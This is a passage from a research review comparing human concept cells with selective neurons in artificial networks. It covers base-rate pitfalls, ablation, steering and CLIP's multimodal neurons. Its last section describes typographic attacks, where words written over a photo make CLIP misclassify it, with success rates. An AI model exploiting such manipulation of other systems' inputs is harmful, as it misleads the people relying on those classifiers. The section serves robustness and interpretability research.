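One of these neurons preferred a picture of a tie. When a strawberry followed the tie and the patient had to compare them, the neuron fired again while the strawberry was on the screen. Thirty-three of the 61 neurons behaved this way, firing about 400 milliseconds later than they did to their preferred pictures.

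Two control tasks kept the same sequence of pictures but removed the need to compare them. In one, patients counted red crosses that appeared between the pictures. In the other, the question named a third item, and patients compared each picture with that item. The late response to the second picture disappeared in both tasks, so it was not activity left over from the tie. But when the question named the tie, roughly a quarter to a third of the neurons fired during both of the following pictures, though neither showed a tie. There was no significant late response when patients judged which picture was brighter, a comparison that does not require thinking about what the pictures show.

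The firing of these cells therefore depends partly on what the patient is thinking about. It is also related to whether a memory forms. Mackay, Reber and colleagues (2024), in *Concept and location neurons in the human brain*, recorded neurons while patients learned where items belonged. Concept cells, and neurons in the parahippocampal cortex that responded more to particular locations, fired more on trials that the patients encoded successfully. This does not prove that the extra firing stored the memory, because closer attention could both improve memory and increase firing.

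### A picture story and a night's sleep

According to one theory of memory, the hippocampus stores a new experience in a weak form, and reactivation during sleep makes it durable. Much of the evidence comes from rodents. Their hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires when the animal is at a particular location. When the animal later rests or sleeps, these cells fire again in the same order, which is called replay.

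In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, researchers in Bonn looked for similar reactivation in 17 patients over 40 nights. In the morning they identified pictures that made neurons fire, and they built a slide story from up to 12 of them. Each slide had a picture, a title and a few sentences connecting it to the slides before and after. That evening, before showing the patient the story, they checked the responses again in a short screening that also included written names. The patient then studied the slides and told the story six times, and told it once more the next morning. Patients recalled 98.7% of the items on the last evening attempt and 93.9% in the morning.

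The electrodes recorded all night and yielded 1,415 units, 86 of them concept cells in the strict sense.

#### Firing before recall

When patients told the story, each picture appeared only after they had named it. In the five seconds before it appeared, concept cells in the hippocampus and amygdala fired more if the item was their preferred one, while those in the parahippocampal cortex did not.

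That window includes the patient saying the name, and concept cells can respond to spoken names, so hearing the word may account for some of the firing. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, avoided this problem in another story experiment by aligning their recordings to the start of the spoken name. A decoder could identify who or what the patient was about to name up to 2.5 seconds before the patient spoke.

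#### Firing together during sleep

Hippocampal concept cells fired about as often in slow-wave sleep, the deepest stage, as while the patient was awake (1.97 versus 2.28 spikes per second, not a significant difference). They fired less in REM sleep, at 1.81 spikes per second. They were especially active during ripples, brief bursts of fast oscillation in the hippocampus that researchers associate with replay in rodents. But neurons that responded to none of the pictures increased their firing by nearly as much, so activity during ripples alone does not show that the brain is reactivating the story.

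Pairs of cells provide better evidence. The researchers divided the recording into 250-millisecond bins, counted each cell's spikes in every bin and calculated the correlation between the two cells' counts. For ripples, they used each ripple as one bin. A correlation of 0 means the counts are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together.

| Period | Pairs of concept cells | Pairs of non-responsive neurons with similar firing rates |
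|---|---|---|
| Awake | 0.039 | 0.006 |
| Slow-wave sleep | 0.039 | 0.018 |
| Ripples in slow-wave sleep | 0.182 | 0.040 |

All three differences are significant, but they come from only 14 pairs of concept cells, or 13 for the ripples. The choice of comparison group is a bigger weakness. Concept cells may fire together more than other neurons at night whatever the patient did that evening, so concept cells whose concepts were not in the story would have been a better comparison.

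To test whether learning mattered, the researchers used a larger group of 114 pairs of selective neurons in the hippocampus, without requiring the neurons to respond to names. The half of the pairs that fired together most during recall also fired together more than the other half during learning, in the hour afterwards and in slow-wave sleep. The researchers detected no such difference before the experiment.

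A second analysis of the same pairs is less convincing. It compared each pair's tendency to fire together during recall with its tendency in another period. The correlation was 0.22 for the period before the experiment and 0.20 for slow-wave sleep. Only the sleep correlation was significant, because it came from 110 pairs instead of 53. Some of these neurons may already have tended to fire together before the patient read the story.

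#### No replay of the story's order

Many pairs of selective neurons had a preferred firing order. In the hippocampus during slow-wave sleep, the second neuron usually followed the first within 25 milliseconds, which is quick enough to change the strength of a connection between them.

This order did not match the story. In slow-wave sleep, 11 of 28 hippocampal pairs fired in the order in which their concepts appeared, as did 11 of 32 while the patient was awake. Half would be expected by chance. A significant result in sleep required at least 20 of the 28 pairs, so the test could have missed a modest tendency to follow the story, but both counts were slightly below half.

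The researchers think the difference from rodents arises because the cells acquire their tuning at different times. Place cells seem to have a preferred firing order before the animal enters a new environment, and the hippocampus can assign them to successive locations in that order. Concept cells are already tuned to their concepts when the story begins. If the cell for a patient's brother tends to fire just before the cell for a favourite actress, a story in which the actress comes first cannot make the two cells swap concepts.

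The patients did remember the order, so the brain must store it in some other way. It may do so in the anterior temporal neocortex, where another team has reported firing sequences specific to particular memories. It is also unproven that the joint firing helped the patients remember, because they forgot so little overnight that there was hardly any difference in memory to explain.

### Whether context changes the response

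People can usually tell apart memories of two dinners with the same friend at different restaurants. In rodents, hippocampal neurons often change their responses when the environment or task changes, so each situation has its own pattern of activity. Two recent studies tested whether human neurons do the same.

Rey and colleagues taught nine patients four short stories, two about each of two people (or, in some sessions, two places). In one story, the narrator meets Jackie Chan while visiting the Iguazu waterfalls at Christmas, and in another, Chan appears in a completely different situation. A hippocampal neuron that responded to the television host Diego Topa fired at about 25 spikes a second in both stories about him.

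Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, used the comparison task from 2021 and treated the question as the context.

| | Rey and colleagues, 2025 | Bausch and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Which of two stories the person or place appeared in | Which of five questions came before the pictures |
| Patients | 9 | 16 |
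| Units recorded | 737 | 3,109 |
| Units whose firing depended on the person, place or thing | 33 | 597 |
| Of these, also affected by context | 1 (3%) | 73 (12%) |
| Other units affected by context | 0 of 704 | 127 of 2,512 (5%) |

Neither study required its cells to respond to names, so the results cover more than concept cells in the strict sense. Both found that most cells respond to a person or thing in the same way regardless of context.

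The 2025 and 2026 studies differ on whether other neurons carry the context. In the 2026 study, one neuron fired in response to every picture that followed the question "Older?". Such context neurons were most common in the hippocampus, where they made up 9% of units. In the 2025 study, a decoder using all the recorded units identified the right person or place 84% of the time but the right story only 46% of the time. Chance was 50% for both.

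The kind of context probably explains much of this. Patients had to keep the question in mind to know what to do with the pictures, whereas a story was only the background to a photograph of Chan that looked the same both times. The 2026 study also had 300 trials per session, compared with at most 60 in the study by Rey and colleagues, so it could detect smaller effects. Rey and colleagues partly address this concern with an equivalence test, which found responses to the two stories statistically equivalent in at least 95% of cases.

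If the cells for the friend fire identically at both dinners, something else must distinguish the memories. Rey and colleagues suggest that the memories differ in which assemblies are active together, the friend's with the first restaurant's or the friend's with the second's. The 2026 recordings may contain a trace of such a link. During and after the task, but not before it, the firing of picture-selective neurons in the entorhinal cortex predicted that of context neurons in the hippocampus about 40 milliseconds later. This result comes from 40 pairs of neurons in six sessions, only three of which showed a significant peak on their own.

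Memories can still get mixed up if they are stored only as links between pairs of concepts. Someone who met Ana in Paris at Christmas, Ana in London at Easter, and Ben in Paris at Easter would link Ana with Paris, Ana with Easter, and Paris with Easter. Those links alone would support a false memory of meeting Ana in Paris at Easter. A neuron that fired only for one particular meeting would prevent the error.

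Kolibius, Roux and colleagues (2023), in *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans*, argue that some neurons represent individual episodes. In their study, people imagined unique episodes and later recalled them. Arruda and Quian Quiroga are not persuaded, because the study compared encoding and recall on a single trial. A cell that represents a person in the episode would fire both times, so it could be mistaken for a cell that represents the whole episode. Telling the two apart requires two episodes that share a person, as in the stories about Jackie Chan.

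The 2026 study found 50 neurons that responded to particular combinations of picture and question. Bausch and colleagues regard them as a small minority, but neurons for any one combination may be no rarer than neurons for a single concept, such as Jennifer Aniston. The group included 2.3% of hippocampal neurons, and the task had 20 combinations. If each neuron represented one combination, about 0.1% of hippocampal neurons would respond to any given one, not far below the 0.15% that Magyar and Collins's model implies for a single concept. This comparison is rough because the researchers chose pictures already known to make neurons fire, and a neuron in this group may respond to more than one combination.

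## How selectivity is measured in artificial networks, and how the measures mislead

Artificial neurons are far easier to test than neurons in a patient's brain. Even so, researchers have reached opposite conclusions about similar neurons, largely because they measured selectivity in different ways.

### Finding out what a neuron responds to

The most common method is to run a large dataset through the network and look at the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly. If most of the top 60 photographs contain lamps, the neuron looks like a lamp detector. The method is quick, but it doesn't show which lamps fail to activate the neuron or which other things activate it weakly. Some images will also rank highest even if the neuron has no real preference. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) therefore discards top-ranked images whose activation is not well above the neuron's median.

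Experimenters can also synthesise an input that strongly activates a neuron. They start with an arbitrary image, calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, adjust the pixels to raise it, and repeat. According to *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023), this method is based on the assumption that the image that activates a neuron most shows what the neuron encodes.

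Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested whether people can interpret such images. They used AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, and made 100 images for each of about 3,300 neurons. Volunteers said whether a neuron's images had an object, animal or place in common. For 59% of the neurons in the output layer, where training assigns each neuron to one category, at least 80% of the volunteers said yes. In the two inner layers tested, this was true of only 4% and 3% of the neurons. Even when volunteers agreed on an object for a neuron in those layers, it usually didn't match the photograph that activated the neuron most.

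Ranking by average precision starts with a concept instead of a neuron. The experimenter labels every input as showing the concept or not, then sorts the inputs by a neuron's activation, highest first. At each input that shows the concept, the precision is the share of inputs up to that point that show it. The average precision is the mean of these values. If the only three photographs of Halle Berry come first, second and fourth, the precisions are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the average precision is 0.92. A neuron that ranks every input showing the concept above all the others scores 1, and an unrelated neuron scores roughly the share of inputs that show the concept.

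The most thorough method samples the whole range of activations. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) took texts from the bottom, middle and top of the range that a language-model neuron covers for its main topic, and found that the subject can change across that range. For one neuron, texts near the lower edge were closer to world news or sport. There is still a reason to focus on the highest activations. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) examined directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, and found that only the highest activations reliably indicated a concept. Many words labelled as joyful scored no higher on a direction for joy than other words did.

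### Why a near-perfect score can hide mostly false alarms

Suppose a neuron fires on every image of a certain person and on 1% of all other images, always with the same strength. If we pick one image of the person and one other image at random, the image of the person draws a stronger response 99% of the time and an equal response 1% of the time. The ROC area, which the 2005 experiment used to test brain cells, counts ties as half, so it is 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.995.

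Now suppose the person appears in 1 image in 10,000. A million images include 100 of the person, and the neuron fires on all of them. It also fires on 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 images, so about 99% of its responses are to something else.

The ROC area does not reveal this because it compares rates and ignores how many images each rate applies to. The same neuron would give these average results in three test sets:

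| Test set | Images of the person | Other images that activate the neuron | Share of responses that are to the person | ROC area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A million images, person rare | 100 | 9,999 | 1% | 0.995 |
| 100 pictures, seven of the person | 7 | 0.9 | 88% | 0.995 |
| 100 pictures, half of the person | 50 | 0.5 | 99% | 0.995 |

Average precision would reveal the problem in the first set, where it is about 0.01, but not in the third, where it is about 0.99. A better measure helps only if the concept is about as rare in the test set as in the network's usual inputs.

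Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, checked 18 measures for failures of this kind. In one test, they took labels that fit a neuron well, deleted half at random and checked whether the score fell by more than 0.001. It should fall, because half of the inputs that activate the neuron no longer have the label. The area under the neuron's ROC curve fell in only 53% of cases, whereas the area under its precision-recall curve, which is almost the same as average precision, fell in 99%.

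The other test doubled the number of inputs given a label by adding random ones. Scores based only on top-activating examples never fell. For the same reason, if a neuron responds to cats and dogs, someone who sees only its top images can't tell that the label "animal" is too broad. Five measures passed both tests, including the plain correlation between activation and label.

A single brain recording session uses too few pictures to measure low response rates precisely. A neuron that responds to 1% of other things has a 45% chance of staying silent for 80 unrelated pictures (0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45), and would then get a perfect score. Even if a neuron is silent for all 80, its true response rate could be as high as 3.7% at the 95% confidence level. The Aniston unit's ROC area of 1.00 therefore can't show whether it responds to one thing in 10,000 or one in 100.

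A neuron with many false alarms can still be useful when combined with others. If two such neurons have unrelated false alarms, both fire on only 1 in 10,000 other images, and half of their joint responses are to the person. With three neurons, 99% of the joint responses are to the person. This fits the 2005 paper's claim that a very small number of neurons, rather than a single one, can reveal who is in the picture.

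### The Monarch butterfly neuron

Gale and colleagues found a real example of the base-rate problem in AlexNet. They recorded about 5,200 neurons in its last three inner layers while the network processed the 721,536 photographs it had classified correctly. One neuron looked like a detector for Monarch butterflies, because 59 of the 60 images that activated it most showed one. But the set contained 1,241 Monarch images, so those 59 were only about 5% of the total, and another 72 did not activate the neuron at all.

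The neuron also scored 0.92 on a widely used index of class selectivity:

selectivity = (mean for preferred category − mean for all others) / (sum of the two means)

The index runs from 0 to 1, but a neuron can score close to 1 even when most of the photographs that activate it are not of its preferred class. Suppose a neuron's activation is 40 for every Monarch and for 4% of the other photographs, and zero for the rest. Its mean activation is 40 for Monarchs and 1.6 for the other photographs, so the index is (40 − 1.6)/(40 + 1.6) = 0.92. Yet about 28,800 other photographs activate the neuron as strongly as the 1,241 Monarchs do. In one layer of AlexNet, about two thirds of the neurons scored above 0.9.

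The neuron with the best balance of hits and false positives in the study also preferred Monarchs. The paper reports that over 99% of the images above the neuron's best threshold showed something else, but the share can't be above about 98%. The hit rate exceeded the false positive rate by 0.91, so at most 9% of the other images can have passed the threshold. The neuron is still a poor detector on its own.

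Gale and colleagues, who include Jeffrey Bowers, conclude that none of these neurons should be called an object detector. Their strictest measure is the share of a category's images that activate a neuron more than every image outside the category, and the highest score was 8%. One mislabelled photograph among 720,000 could greatly lower a neuron's score. No concept cell has been given a comparable test, and the Halle Berry unit was compared across only about 90 other stimuli. The paper also concludes, more modestly and with good support, that the neuron responds to some feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other things.

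### A neuron whose apparent meaning changed with the dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, examined neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, an early language model from Google. The kind of sentence that activated it most depended on the dataset. In questions from the website Quora, the top sentences were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, they were about historical events and included dates. In novels, they were about people pulling out objects, such as a document or a walkie-talkie.

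The researchers then studied 25 randomly selected neurons using about 625,000 sentences from four datasets. Two people looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained the sentences that activated a neuron most or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets but only 14% of the random ones, so they were not just imagining the patterns. But each neuron showed an average of 2.5 different patterns across the datasets, and random directions showed patterns about as often as single neurons, in 82% of cases.

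The paper's main explanation is that each dataset occupies its own region of the model's activation space, and similar sentences lie close together within it. Along any direction in that space, the most extreme sentences in a dataset tend to be close together and so share a topic. A hospital session that shows only celebrities could mislead in a similar way, because the best stimulus for any neuron will be a celebrity.

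Some meanings did hold up. For 1.9% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less frequent in all four datasets as the neuron's activation rose. To guard against the illusion, *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) drew its examples from a more varied collection of text and studied only neurons that promote a particular next word. These choices make a consistent pattern more convincing but leave most neurons unexamined.

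The finding about random directions may also be specific to what Bolukbasi and colleagues measured. Their "neurons" were coordinates of the layer's output, not the feed-forward neurons inside it. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier work on image networks which found that single neurons match meaningful concepts more closely than random directions do.

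### Ablation and whether selective neurons matter

A neuron can respond to a concept without affecting anything the network does. Ablation tests for an effect by fixing the neuron's activation, usually at zero or at its average, and measuring what the network can no longer do.

For *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues ablated neurons one at a time in three image classifiers and compared the damage with each neuron's class selectivity. In a network that recognised handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In one trained on small photographs from ten categories, it was −0.428, so ablating more selective neurons tended to do less harm, though early layers accounted for most of this effect. The researchers warned that studying highly selective neurons may be a misleading way to understand a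 network.

The study used the same index that gave the Monarch neuron 0.92, so the measure could be part of the problem. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because the results were similar with mutual information, which also counts information a neuron carries about several categories.

Zhou and colleagues answered that overall accuracy was the wrong measure. In a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of place, they ablated a neuron that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy for youth hostels fell by 23% and for bedrooms by 15%. A large drop in one of 365 categories has little effect on the average. For more than half the neurons in that layer, ablation caused a drop of over 10% in some category, and the maximum drop tended to be larger for more selective neurons.

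Choosing the largest of 365 drops in accuracy exaggerates the effect, since accuracy on some categories will fall by chance. The researchers also found that removing the five neurons that mattered most for a category cut its accuracy by 28% on average, while removing random neurons made almost no difference. But they chose those five for the damage their removal caused, so the comparison shows that a few neurons matter to a category, not that selective neurons do.

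Ablation tests can miss a neuron's role when several neurons carry the same information, because removing one may do nothing even though the network depends on the group. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, avoided this problem by changing how much selectivity networks learned, using a term in the training objective that rewarded or penalised the average selectivity index. One network kept its accuracy when its selectivity was reduced by a factor of 2.5, and lost only about 2% when its selectivity fell almost to zero. Another improved by over 2% with less selectivity, and extra selectivity made all the networks perform worse.

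These networks could therefore learn to classify images while having few selective neurons, but that doesn't show that an ordinary network makes no use of the ones it has. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity matters early in training, an effect that ablating neurons after training can't reveal.

In language models, the effect of ablating one neuron is often too small to measure reliably. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, ablated neurons in a small reasoning model with 250,880 feed-forward neurons. The median effect of ablating one was about a quarter of the smallest change the experiment could reliably detect. When neurons were ranked by importance on two halves of the data, the rankings had a correlation of 0.06, compared with 0.78 for groups of 100 neurons. However,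 the study measured importance for reasoning in general, and a neuron for one person might matter only in sentences about that person, just as the bed neuron mattered mainly for bedrooms and hostels.

Ablation experiments need to measure effects on the target concept and on unrelated tasks separately. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with groups of neurons selected for their estimated effect on language tasks. Ablating them cut performance on other language tasks by 20.4% and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%.

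Ablation experiments also need a comparison with ablating random neurons, ideally the same number from the same layers. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) borrows this control from studies of brain damage. The value that ablated neurons are set to also matters, because an unusual value can disrupt the network by itself. Morcos and colleagues found that setting neurons to their average did more damage than setting them to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) ablated groups of neurons in language models, and its main findings held with either method.

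### Steering and its controls

Steering changes the value of a neuron or direction to see whether the output changes with it. It can show that an activation is enough to produce an effect, whereas ablation shows whether the effect depends on that activation.

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) audited claims about brain-like representations in 17 language models. They tested single neurons that appeared highly selective for concepts such as Paris. In a representative model, the gap between a neuron's activations for its concept and for other things was about six standard deviations in the data used to select the neuron, but only two in new data. The gap shrank because choosing the best of many thousands of neurons favours those that happened to do well on the selection data.

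Fixing one of these neurons at a high value degraded the text and did not introduce the concept. Adding a whole direction for Paris worked better, turning a neutral story towards the Eiffel Tower while keeping it fluent. The audit requires four controls for such a claim:

- Choose the neuron or direction, the layer and the strength with one set of data, and test them with another.
- Scale the change to the typical size of the model's activations, because the same raw number can be a small push in one model and a large one in another.
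- Check that the change favours the target over a matched alternative, such as Paris over Tokyo, that the alternative's direction does the reverse, and that random directions do neither.
- Compare the scores with those for shuffled labels or made-up concepts, and report the uncertainty.

Testing a direction at only one steering strength can also mislead. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, steered a direction whose top examples were disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, a small model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. At the highest setting it gave none, although strengthening the direction should have produced more. At a medium setting, the model switched to the voice of a contemplative philosopher, but only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. Common checks for repetition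 missed much of the damage and found no problem in some text whose variety of words had fallen to a third of normal.

### Neurons for personality concepts

Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, applied several of these methods to the Big Five, a standard division of personality into traits such as extraversion and agreeableness. They gave language models 60 statements from a personality questionnaire, 12 for each trait, and asked which trait each statement described. Neurons identified this way respond to descriptions of a trait, which does not show that the model itself has the trait.

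For each trait, the researchers ranked the neurons in Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, by average precision. They then raised the activations of the top 30% for a target trait to the 99th percentile of their values for that trait's statements, and lowered the activations of the neurons for the correct trait to the 1st percentile. To test whether this changed the model's internal representation, they used a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the trait from a layer's activations. For some traits, the probe's prediction switched to the target in over 80% of cases.

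The model's own answers were harder to change. They shifted to the target in up to about half of cases, and attempts to produce "agreeableness" or "negative emotionality" often produced "extraversion" instead. Changing neurons in only one layer had almost no effect. The "generated text" was only one label from a list of five, so the experiment doesn't show whether the neurons affect an ordinary conversation.

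The probe result is weak evidence that the ranking mattered. Setting 30% of the neurons to values typical of statements about extraversion largely recreates the activity those statements cause, so a probe trained on the same 60 statements should then report extraversion. The paper describes no comparison with random sets of neurons of equal size. Each trait also made up 20% of the statements, so a neuron with high average precision may still respond mostly to other things in ordinary text, where descriptions of extraversion are much rarer.

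A group of 30% is also far larger than the roughly 0.15% of hippocampal neurons estimated to respond to any one concept.

### No equivalent test in people

Nobody has been able to silence a single identified concept cell in a person and see what changes. A current through the micro-wires used to record these cells would affect every neuron around the tip, so they can't silence just one. Researchers can observe that a cell fires before a patient names someone, or more strongly on trials the patient remembers, but they can't remove that firing and repeat the trial.

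Silencing one cell would probably change nothing, because so many others respond to the same concept. For a useful test, researchers would have to silence a large share of these cells without silencing neighbouring ones, and they can't locate all the cells that respond to the concept.

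## Neurons in CLIP that respond to photographs, drawings and written words

The best-known artificial counterparts of concept cells are in CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2021 and many later systems use to process images. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP neurons that each respond to one person or theme in photographs, drawings and written words, and compares them to the Halle Berry cell.

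### Training on pictures and their captions

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, which consists of two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. CLIP measures how similar two embeddings are by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

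During training, CLIP receives a batch of pictures with their captions and computes the similarity of every picture to every caption.

| | "Spider-Man swings into action" | "The Eiffel Tower at night" | "A garden spider on its web" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of Spider-Man | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Picture of the Eiffel Tower | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Picture of a spider | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Each row is a multiple-choice question about which caption belongs to the picture. CLIP multiplies the similarities by a scale factor, which it also learns, and converts them into probabilities. With a factor of 10, the probability of the right caption for the Spider-Man picture is

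exp(3) / (exp(3) + exp(1) + exp(2)) ≈ 0.67

The loss for this row is 0.41, the negative logarithm of that probability, and training adjusts both encoders to reduce it. If the similarity of the matching pair rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the probability rises to 0.94 and the loss falls to 0.07. The loss for each column is calculated the same way, using the probability of matching a caption to its picture, and the total loss is the average over rows and columns.

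Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs, drawn from 400 million that they had collected online. With so many wrong captions to reject, an encoder often needs to detect more than a man at a lectern. The right caption probably names him, so an encoder that can identify politicians has an advantage.

The matching task may not be essential for such neurons to form, because Goh and colleagues found neurons that looked similar in an earlier version that learned to write captions word by word.

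CLIP can use the same comparison to classify pictures. A user writes a caption for each category, such as "A photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the caption most similar to the picture.

### Words as pixels

Goh and colleagues studied only the image encoder, which has no text input, so a neuron they report as responding to the word "spider" responds to a picture of the written word. A match between a photograph in the image encoder and a typed word in the text encoder would be less surprising, because CLIP is trained to produce such matches. Goh and colleagues suggest that this kind of match is more like a human neuron's response to a spoken name.

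CLIP's image encoder cannot take sound, so its neurons have never been tested with anything like the synthetic voice that made the Oprah Winfrey cell fire. It is fairer to compare their responses to written words with the human cells' responses to written names in the 2005 experiment, which the patients also saw on a screen.

The study covered four CLIP models, all convolutional networks, and focused on a mid-sized one. In a convolutional network, each neuron applies the same weights at every position in the image, so it can respond to a face wherever the face appears. The last convolutional layer of the mid-sized model has about 2,560 neurons. For each neuron they examined, Goh and colleagues looked at synthesised images and at the dataset images and English words, drawn as images, that activated it most.

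### Spider-Man and Halle Berry

The first multimodal neuron that Goh et al. noticed in CLIP was neuron 244, which responds to Spider-Man. They also compare it with a neuron from an older image classifier that was not trained on captions.

| | Halle Berry cell | CLIP's Spider-Man neuron | Face neuron in the older network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Berry, including in costume | Spider-Man in costume, and spiders | People's faces |
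| Drawings | Sketches of Berry | Comics of Spider-Man, and spider icons | No significant response |
| Written words | "Halle Berry" | "spider" and others | No significant response |

The CLIP neuron that responds to Spider-Man also responds to spiders, which share part of his name and appear in his emblem but are a different thing. The equivalent for the Halle Berry cell would be a response to berries. The CLIP neuron also responds to heroes and villains from the Spider-Man films and comics, so it seems to cover a theme centred on Spider-Man.

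Goh and colleagues checked a sample of 50 neurons from the last convolutional layer and judged 76% to be interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%). Another 18% were polysemantic, though each meaning was clear, and 6% made no sense to them. They made these judgements themselves, mostly from the strongest activations. BERT's neurons also looked meaningful when judged this way, but random directions looked just as meaningful. Goh and colleagues found single neurons in CLIP easier to interpret than random directions, but they describe this as an impression and give no count.

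Many of the neurons fall into families, such as those for emotions, religions, holidays, brands, art styles and colours. The yellow neuron fires for the colour and for images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". By a conservative estimate, about 4% of the neurons respond to a region of the world. Such a neuron may fire for a country's name, buildings and clothing, and for the matching part of an unlabelled world map.

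Some of the polysemantic neurons respond to several things whose names have similar spellings. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Meaning alone does not explain this grouping, so spelling still influences some neurons in the last layer.

#### The Donald Trump neuron

Every CLIP model in the study had a neuron for Donald Trump. Goh and colleagues divided the full activation range of the one in their main model into equal steps, drew images from each step and sorted about 650 of them into categories by hand, without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. More than 90% of the images with activations over 30 standard deviations above zero were related to Trump.

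These images came from the same kind of data as the training set, where pictures of Trump appear at their usual low rate. The 90% figure therefore avoids the base-rate problem that made AlexNet's Monarch butterfly neuron look so selective. But it describes only the strongest activations. Strong activations are much rarer than weak ones, so most images that activate the neuron at all produce activations well below 30. The figure also doesn't measure how many pictures of Trump leave the neuron inactive.

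For a more even comparison, Goh and colleagues collected photographs of eleven public figures speaking at a microphone. Photographs of Trump activated the neuron most, and photographs of his colleagues, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, activated it more weakly. Photographs of Martin Luther King Jr. produced a negative activation before the nonlinearity removed negative values. The neuron seems to respond more strongly to figures whom people associate more closely with Trump.

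Concept cells also respond to related people, but usually about equally strongly to each. The response of CLIP's Trump neuron declines gradually from Trump to Pence to less closely related politicians. This looks more like a graded code for meaning than the nearly binary firing that Rey and colleagues recorded in patients.

A second neuron activates most strongly for flags, country names and other national symbols, and above all for the word "Ghana". It activates far more often at medium strength, mostly in response to people's ethnicity. Looking only at the images that activate it most strongly would miss this.

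Goh and colleagues advise against calling these units "concept neurons" because the name might encourage people to read too much into them. They prefer to think of each unit as a visual version of a topic, like the broad themes that language models learn from text. They also distinguish the units from grandmother cells, because the units respond to so many associated things.

### Recognising people and emotions without a dedicated neuron

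CLIP recognises far more people than it has person neurons. According to Goh and colleagues, it represents the vast majority of them with combinations of neurons that often have related meanings. The Trump neuron, for example, helps represent Pence. They found no neuron for Jennifer Aniston, but a neuron for the sitcom *Friends* responds to her.

Emotions show how such combinations work, because English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons. The match between a picture and a caption is roughly a weighted sum,

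match ≈ a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

where each *a* is the activation of one neuron in the image encoder and each *w* is the weight that the caption gives to it. Goh and colleagues calculated these weights for captions such as "I am feeling jealous" and then looked for a few neurons that were enough to tell the emotions apart. They wrote the results as sums:

- jealous = success + grumpy
- bored = relaxed + grumpy
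- surprised = celebration + shock
- intimate = soft smile + heart − sick

As a check, the researchers raised the activation of the neuron with the largest weight in each sum while CLIP processed a blank image. The image then matched the emotion word more closely, so these neurons influence the output. However, the sums are tidier than the raw results because the researchers removed neurons that responded to pairs of letters. Other sums reflect prejudices in the training data. For example, the sum for "confident" includes a neuron for overweight people.

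The same approach works for objects. Goh and colleagues trained a simple classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, using an average of only three CLIP neurons per category. The right category was among its top five predictions for 56.4% of the photographs. That is poor by modern standards, but five random guesses would include the right category only 0.5% of the time. A few neurons therefore carry a lot of information about what is in a picture, which resembles what the 2005 paper meant by an explicit code.

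### When a written word overrides the picture

If a CLIP neuron responds to both an object and its written name, writing that name on a different object should make CLIP misclassify the second object. Goh and colleagues tested this and called the result a typographic attack. CLIP's top label for a photograph of a chihuahua was "Chihuahua", with a probability of 17.5%. When they wrote "pizza" eight times over the photograph, CLIP gave "pizza" a probability of 83.7%.

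They then tried several words on 1,000 ImageNet photographs each and counted how often the target category became CLIP's first choice.

| Target category | Added text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | three dollar signs | 7.0% | 36.4% |

(The article's text gives 97% for the most successful attack, but the highest rate in its table is 95.4%.)

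The researchers found three of these attacks by looking at neurons. One neuron that responded to piggy banks also responded to "price", "cheap" and the dollar sign, and another that responded to waste containers also responded to "trash" and "garbage". In both cases, the neuron's responses predicted a mistake that the whole network would make.

The result is more informative because the classifier was a linear probe on CLIP's image encoder, trained on labelled photographs, and did not match images to captions. The word "trash" must therefore have activated some of the same neurons as photographs of bins to produce the answer "waste container". Writing in some ImageNet photographs may have helped a little, but photographs of cats are unlikely to contain the word "meow".

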